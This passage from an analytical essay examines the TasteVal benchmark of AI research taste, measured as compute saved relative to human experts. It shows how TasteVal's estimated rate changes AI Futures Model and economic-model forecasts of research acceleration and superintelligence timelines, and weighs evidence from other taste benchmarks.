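TasteVal also comes closer than the surveys to measuring the human ratio, because several people attempted the same task with the same chip and coding agent. In an appendix, Jaffe and Sherburn plot the range from the 30th to the 70th percentile of human runs and describe "a large variance in human performance", but they do not quantify it.

The plot cannot be used to estimate a top-to-median ratio because it shows scores rather than compute saved, and it pools all eight tasks. With about three experts per task, the best is typically only 0.8 standard deviations above the median. That expert would have about 1.4 times the median researcher's taste if the 99.9th-percentile researcher is worth four median ones, and about 1.7 times if the ratio is eight. Three runs on each of eight tasks are too few to distinguish between these two cases, especially since each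 expert made only one attempt and some will have been lucky.

Jaffe and Sherburn could learn more from their records by calculating every expert's compute multiplier, not just the best one's. The repeated AI runs would help separate skill from luck, because six attempts by the same model at the same task differ only by luck. If the experts' results vary more than the AI's, the extra variation probably comes from skill or specialist knowledge. Each expert would have to attempt several tasks to show whether the same people consistently do better.

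### What a direct measurement replaces

TasteVal measures the combined effect of the AI Futures Model's taste slope and top-to-median ratio. If the compute that AIs save doubles at a known rate, a modeller can use that rate whether the best human is worth two median researchers or ten. The condition for a taste-only singularity then does not involve human researchers.

The ratio still matters for any milestone defined by human rank. The table converts TasteVal results into ranks. It assumes that TasteVal's experts resemble researchers at a leading AI company and that each baseline is a typical best of three. The last column also assumes that the multiplier keeps doubling every three months.

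| Top-to-median ratio | Opus 5.5, in standard deviations above the median | Multiplier needed to match the 99.9th percentile | Multiplier needed for a SIAR's taste | Months from Opus 5.5 to a SIAR's taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 44 | 13 |
| 6.25 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 150 | 18 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 540 | 24 |

If the ratio is 2, Opus 5.5 is already far better than the best human researchers at this kind of task, but if it is 10, Opus 5.5 is only in the top 3%. A higher ratio also makes the SIAR arrive later. AI taste on any given date is the same in every row, however, so the ratio matters little for predicting how fast AI research will be going in 2028.

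Defining the milestones by compute saved would be simpler. A company could test whether an AI needs a tenth of the compute the best expert needs, but not whether it is nine standard deviations above the median.

### Substitution into the AI Futures Model

Jaffe and Sherburn put their measurement into the AI Futures Model using the settings that Kokotajlo chose in August 2026. Under those settings, AI taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whereas on TasteVal it has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025.

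| Result | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of ASI | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of ASI before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

In the model, b is the length of each doubling of uplift relative to the one before. The next table applies the formula for b to Kokotajlo's median settings to show how much depends on the rate. It leaves out the training runs added to the model in August.

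| Index points per doubling of taste | Where the rate comes from | b |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Fast end of TasteVal's 95% interval | 0.63 |
| 4.6 | TasteVal's estimate | 0.70 |
| 8 | Kokotajlo's August settings | 0.89 |
| 8.8 | Slow end of TasteVal's 95% interval | 0.95 |
| 9.5 | Break-even | 1 |
| 15.7 | TasteVal before December 2025 | 1.57 |

With TasteVal's estimate, feedback from taste is as strong as it was in AI 2027. The estimate supports faster growth than Kokotajlo's existing setting implies, but its 95% interval includes that setting, so the setting can't be ruled out.

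The forecast also depends on the recent rate continuing. The older trend would give no taste-only singularity in the median case, and the newer one covers less than a year and about three doublings, from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5. With a ratio of 4, reaching a SIAR's taste would take more than four further doublings. TasteVal gives no reason why the trend changed, so it is hard to say how long the new one will last. Separately, Lifland and colleagues think each additional point on the capability index has recently been raising the uplift by a larger factor. Extrapolating that increase gives a SAR in July or December 2027, depending on the starting assumptions.

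Lifland's and Halstead's August settings, unlike Kokotajlo's, already reflect TasteVal's early results, so the same substitution would count those results twice and exaggerate the change in their forecasts. All three forecasters also supported the test's design, so it is not a fully independent check on their model.

The ASI date moves by only a year and a half partly because AIs must first automate coding. Lifland and colleagues' August update put Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder at November 2027, and faster growth in taste presumably does little to bring that date forward. The ASI date also still depends on the human ratio, because the model uses that ratio to define ASI.

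### Substitution into the economic model

Jaffe and Sherburn made a similar calculation with the model from Cunningham and colleagues, whose threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is about 15% more research effort per index point. TasteVal suggests a benefit that this model leaves out, which is that the same experiment compute produces more progress. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, the gain per point is

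ln 2 / 4.6 ≈ 0.151

in logarithmic units, almost exactly the threshold of 0.154. The gain applies only to the part of the budget that pays for experiments. Suppose a company employs no human researchers, spends a share s of its research budget on running AI researchers and spends the rest on experiments. Progress then accelerates if

γs + 0.151(1 − s) > 0.154

where γ is the return to capability in AI labour. If the company splits its budget evenly, γ has to be above about 0.157. Even if it spends only 5% on AI researchers, 0.21 is enough. Most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, 0.15 to 0.3, therefore gives a self-sustaining acceleration.

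The result is weaker for a company that still employs people, because in this formula better AI does not make spending on salaries go further. If a third of the budget goes to human researchers, γ has to be in the upper half of its range for the result to hold. If experiments also take more than about 30% of the budget, no value in the range is high enough.

The calculation is also sensitive to the uncertainty in TasteVal's rate. At the slow end of the interval, each point adds only 0.079 to the value of experiments. A fully automated company that spent three-quarters of its budget on experiments would then need a γ of 0.38, above the plausible range. At the fast end, each point adds 0.224, and experiments alone would be enough if they took about 70% of the budget. The calculation also assumes that γ does not already include some of the benefit of better taste. It suggests to me that research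 taste could decide whether progress accelerates, but I don't take it as evidence that the threshold has been crossed.

 

### Whether the rest of taste keeps up

Both substitutions assume that the parts of taste TasteVal leaves out, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve as fast as the parts it measures. Jaffe and Sherburn say that the forecasts are upper bounds if the unmeasured parts improve more slowly.

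The size of the error depends on how the parts of taste combine. If people keep choosing the problems and AIs save compute on each one, a company gets the full benefit that TasteVal measures, at least until people cannot choose good problems fast enough. If overall taste improves at the average of the two rates and problem choice does not improve at all, taste doubles every 9.2 points, which is barely enough for a taste-only singularity under Kokotajlo's median settings. But if a badly chosen problem wastes all the work that follows, the part that improves more slowly eventually limits overall progress. ronbodkin's model, which has separate stages of research, is closest to this case.

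TasteVal provides some evidence about less tidy problems. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the AI could not see its scores or how the scoring worked. The multiplier fell by about half for Opus 5.0, from 1.12 to 0.54, and by slightly more for the older Opus 4.5, from 0.14 to 0.057. Since the newer model did not lose a larger share, the results show no sign that AIs are improving more slowly on the messy versions, but two models and four tasks are weak evidence. The experts in the comparison could still see their scores, so the AIs' real disadvantage may be smaller.

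Assuming a ratio of 4, Opus 5.5 would fall from 2.7 to 1.1 standard deviations above the median researcher if it lost half of its multiplier in the same way. The lower figure is closer to the filtered AI Futures Model, in which AIs typically reached the median researcher's taste in September 2026.

Jaffe and Sherburn found slower progress in another test, which asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the limit set by random noise. At the current rate, they will not close 90% of it until October 2030. AIs must therefore be getting much of their recent gain in compute efficiency from something other than better predictions. The models also have habits that a good supervisor would correct. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied by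 chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

AIs do much worse when the only standard is expert opinion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers rate research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then tested whether models could tell which of two proposals a researcher preferred. Across 92 pairs, other researchers agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 were both in that group, although the compute multiplier on TasteVal rose roughly tenfold from one to the other.

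This is the best evidence against assuming that all parts of taste improve together, but it has serious weaknesses. With so few pairs, each model's accuracy is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the test could miss a real improvement. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies only about 25% on the 18 pairs that answered the same question. On those 18 pairs, Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, and removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points. Part of the gap may therefore come from misunderstanding the task rather than from poor judgement.

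The human standard is also unreliable. Agreement between the researchers was only 53% before they discussed their ratings and Baig and colleagues removed the less confident ones. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and nobody ran the proposed projects to see who was right. If experienced researchers can barely agree on which proposal is better, it is hard to know how much of a colleague's reputation for choosing good problems reflects skill. The surveys' estimates of the top-to-median ratio have the same problem because they rely on respondents to recognise good taste.

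Other comparisons are more favourable to AIs but do not measure compute saved. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark at Anthropic, who compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. An AI could win that often whether its better decisions each saved a few per cent of the compute or most of it, so a modeller cannot convert 64% into a taste multiplier.

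Jaffe and Sherburn point out that most other tests of research judgement are retrospective. In TastyBench, for example, models rank finished papers. Models from late 2025 were poor at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest, but citations also depend on fashion and the authors' reputations. Neither TastyBench nor TASTE estimates how much faster a company would progress if it followed the AI's advice.

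Even a complete measurement of taste in AI research would leave one part of the forecast untested. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that faster AI research is not evidence that a SAR will quickly lead to AI that beats top experts at everything else. That step may require data from other fields, which an AI cannot get just by choosing better experiments to run on a company's own chips. TasteVal contains only AI research tasks, so it cannot test this step, but the 2028.9 date for ASI also depends on the AI Futures Model being right about it.
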